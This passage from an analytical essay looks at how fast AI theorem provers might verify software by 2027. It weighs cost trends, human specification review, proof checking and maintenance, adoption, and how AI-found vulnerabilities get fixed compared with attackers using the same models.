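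Either trend could also slow down. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on computing. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when METR's figure was still tenfold a year. The same reasoning applies to proofs, because much of the progress in AI provers has also come from reinforcement learning.

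### How much depends on the doubling time

From the beginning of November 2026 to the end of 2027 is 14 months. If the work done per dollar doubles every d months, then after t months a dollar buys 2^(t/d) times as much as today. With the same budget every month, the total over 14 months is:

*total = (d / ln 2) × (2^(14/d) − 1)*

The result is in months of work at today's rate. For d = 2, it is 2.885 × 127, or about 366. The last column below takes the work that $134 million would buy with a two-month doubling time and equal monthly spending, and gives its cost at other doubling times:

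| Doubling time | Work per dollar after 14 months | Total work, in months at today's rate | Cost of the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 128 times today's | 366 | $134 million |
| 3.6 months | 15 times | 72 | about $680 million |
| 9 months | 3 times | 25 | about $2 billion |
| No improvement | the same | 14 | about $3.5 billion |

A doubling time of 3.6 months is still very fast progress, but at that rate the original budget would cover only a fifth of the work.

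Even if the price is now halving every two months, a forecast for the end of 2027 depends heavily on models that don't exist yet. Half of the 366 months' worth of work would get done in the last two months. If the price stopped falling after six months, the total would be only 84 months' worth.

Falling prices also give buyers a reason to wait. With a two-month doubling time, a buyer who saved the whole budget for the last month would get about four times as much work. But their software would go without proofs for more than a year, during which attackers' tools would also improve.

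### What human review does to the total

A faster AI prover speeds up only the proving. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, five of which went into reviewing the specification, and that this review takes as long as before. However fast the prover becomes, the project still takes five days, so the gain is at most 20-fold. Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows the gain for the whole project:

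| Speed-up of the prover | Review is 1% of the old effort | Review is 5% | Review is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9 times | 7 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 50 times | 17 times | 4.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 91 times | 19.6 times | 5 times |
| Unlimited | 100 times | 20 times | 5 times |

If a prover's speed doubled every two months, it would be 128 times as fast after 14 months. A project that initially spent 5 percent of its time on review would be only about 17 times as fast, assuming review didn't speed up. The next doubling of the prover's speed would make the project just 7 percent faster.

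Five percent is an assumption, but it seems about right. Sergey spent about 30 percent of 27 working days, or about eight days, steering Claude on the borrow checker for Move. Without AI, the work would have taken an estimated five months to a person-year, so the steering took between 4 and 9 percent of that time.

For a system like seL4, 5 percent of the old effort is one person-year. Adding reviewers would shorten the wait, but there may not be enough of them. The old effort was half a day per line of C, so at 5 percent each reviewer covers 40 lines a day. Kleppmann guessed that a few hundred people can write such proofs. If 300 of them did nothing but review, they would cover about 2.6 million lines a year, less than four times the size of that one-day migration. The number of possible reviewers is probably larger, because reading a specification takes less training than writing a proof,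 but they would still fall behind quickly if AI wrote most new code.

Some projects need far less human work. Theorem Labs, also called Theorem, used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. A program generated the correctness specifications. Models produced verified translations of 97 percent of the statements on their own. People then spent about two days on six very hard ones, and the models finished the rest. The company estimates that the task would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, so the human work was about 0.3 percent of that. It concludes that verified software engineering can scale "without marginal human oversight".

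That seems right for ports and for crash-freedom, where nobody has to decide what each program is for. It's much less convincing for new software. Lean's creator discusses this growing importance of specifications with Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

Slower growth in AI capabilities would make reviewers' work easier by giving them more time, which a faster prover cannot do. Anthropic has called for "pacing the frontier".

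### Checking long proofs and changing code

Checking can become a bottleneck, just as review can. Suppose an AI prover works for nine minutes and then waits one minute for the checker. If the model becomes 128 times as fast and the checker doesn't change, the round still takes a little over a minute, a gain of about ninefold. Better kernels and checking several parts of a proof at once both help, but proofs about compiled code are very long. At cJSON's rate of about 160 lines of proof per line of C, 200,000 lines of OpenSSL would need 32 million lines of proof, more than twice the length of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was too large for Buzzard's computer.

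Proofs also cost money to maintain. According to *Formal verification goes mainstream 2026*, companies considered proofs too expensive for most code that changes daily. If OpenSSL had a new release every month and each one broke a tenth of the proof, each repair would cost $22,000 at Theorem's price, and ten releases' repairs would cost as much as the original proof. A large company could easily afford this, and repairs would get cheaper as new proofs did.

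AI provers are also good at repairs, as the work on Move showed. But when a change alters what the software is supposed to do, people have to review the specification again. Keeping the specification next to the code helps. According to Lean, a tool called Anneal lets developers write Lean specifications in the documentation comments of Rust code. Otherwise, programmers record the conditions for safe use in those comments only in prose, which no checker can read.

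Running proofs automatically on every change makes them harder to forget. The developers of Rust's standard library do this with four verification tools, and four more are under review. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that contributors wrote almost everything by hand in the first year. They produced 725 harnesses, which are small programs that set up checks for the tool Kani, and more than 50 proofs in another tool, VeriFast, before manual work reached its limit. Kani suits straightforward code, but data structures with many pointers need the kind of reasoning that VeriFast provides. Because no single tool can handle the whole library, someone has to keep several working together even when AI writes the proofs.

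### Getting proofs into use

A proof protects only the people who run the proved version of a program. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* discusses barriers including missing tools, cost and lack of adoption. It predicts that AI will make specifications and proofs cheaper, but that organisational inertia and the difficulty of very large projects may last longer. Funders could therefore support verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines with existing or forthcoming tools, as long as they have a concrete plan for getting people to use the result. Or they could make a riskier investment in AI that can verify more than a million lines. Microsoft's verified cryptographic code, at 16,680 lines of Rust, is well under 200,000 lines.

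Some companies have started by checking descriptions of their designs, which are much smaller than the code. Depot, which sells tools for building software, rewrote the program that deletes old data from its registry. For years it had thought formal verification wasn't worth the trouble, because a faithful description took too long to write. Depot's *Improving system safety with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA+)* reports that AI agents can now write one from the code. Depot then ran a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of such a description, and found that two operations happening at the wrong moment could delete data still in use. Tests and code reviews had missed this bug. The check was useful for finding it, but gives a weaker guarantee than a proof about the code, since an agent could have described the program wrongly.

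Category, a blockchain developer, began even earlier. Its *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how its team started on a set of balance checks when they existed only as a written proposal. The team tried to prove in Rocq that accounts could always pay their fees, and within a few weeks found a bug in the design. A team that finds a flaw at this stage doesn't have to persuade users to install a fix. The proof at first covered only a model of the checks, but the team later proved that the real C++ function is equivalent to the model.

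### Flaws found and flaws fixed

For software already in use, fixes are much slower than discoveries. Anthropic uses Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software and publishes running totals. These were the figures for the year to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
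| Disclosed to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a published fix | 629 |

The number of flaws dropped most at two stages, review and repair. Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic calls human triage and review the "rate limiting step". Only about 12 percent of the disclosed flaws had a known fix, because volunteer or company maintainers have to understand each report, change the code and release a new version, which many users may not install.

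These figures make the delay look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers had only just received some of the reports, and 3,225 of the disclosed flaws went to them without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. But the firms confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they reviewed, which suggests that most of the rest are real too, unless the firms received the most convincing ones first.

The same delay affects proofs about libraries that Claude had to fix first. Even if AI proves most of Nix by the end of 2027, people could still be running older, unproved versions.

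The dashboard's list of 95 CVE records, the standard public entries for known vulnerabilities, also gives an idea of how much a large campaign of no-crash proofs could prevent. Roughly 70 percent concern memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. About a quarter concern flaws that cause no memory error, such as bypassed logins and forged certificates. In one of these, the wolfSSL library decrypted messages protected by ChaCha20-Poly1305 without verifying the tag that reveals tampering, so an attacker could change a payment of 100 to 900 without crashing the program.

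### When attackers and provers use the same models

Supporters of verification argue that defenders can't win by finding and fixing flaws one by one. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, which sells verification work, makes this case. Its strongest point is that a proof removes the need to find each flaw separately. A stronger model may still find a flaw that a hundred patches missed, but it can't find a memory error in code proven to have none on any input, provided that the specification, the checker and the machine model are right. Defenders write that proof once and then maintain it, however much attackers' models improve.

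Proofs can remove a wide range of flaws. Bhargavan sorts most bugs in cryptographic libraries such as OpenSSL into memory errors, wrong results and leaks through side channels such as timing. Verification tools can rule out the first two in C code, if someone has specified the right results. Defenders can also use the newest models on their own code before releasing it, while attackers cannot yet see it.

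Attackers don't need a specification, a reviewer or a maintainer's consent. They can tell at once whether an exploit works, much as a prover can tell whether the checker accepts a proof. They also don't seem to need elaborate tools to find flaws that never cause a crash. When Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs, the simplest worked best. The largest collections of AI-written proofs about ordinary software mostly cover crashes, so for now AI can look for more kinds of flaws than those proofs rule out.

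A flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash shows how much damage a logic bug can do. In one of its private payment systems, the check that stops people from spending the same money twice was missing a condition. Anyone who noticed could have created unlimited counterfeit coins in a currency then worth about $8 billion. The flaw became public in June 2026. According to Axiom, it had survived four years of testing and audits before a security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models. A criminal with access to the same model could have found it first. Trying to prove that nobody can spend a coin twice should also have exposed the flaw, but someone would have had to start the proof before an attack.

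Even if most libraries have proofs, most programs can still contain unproved code for attackers to target. If a program uses 30 libraries and each independently has a 95 percent chance of having a proof, the chance that all 30 have one is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. Nearly four in five such programs would therefore contain at least one unproved library. In practice, the unproved code would probably be concentrated in the largest and most complicated programs, such as web browsers, where attackers already look first.

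Even if an attacker finds a flaw in an unproved library, a verified kernel such as seL4 can limit the damage by confining each program to its own memory and permissions. A flaw in an image reader then doesn't give the attacker access to the user's passwords. Proofs about the kernel and the few programs that guard secrets may protect people sooner than proofs about 95 percent of all other software. The kernel and these programs are also small and change slowly, so reviewers have a better chance of keeping up.
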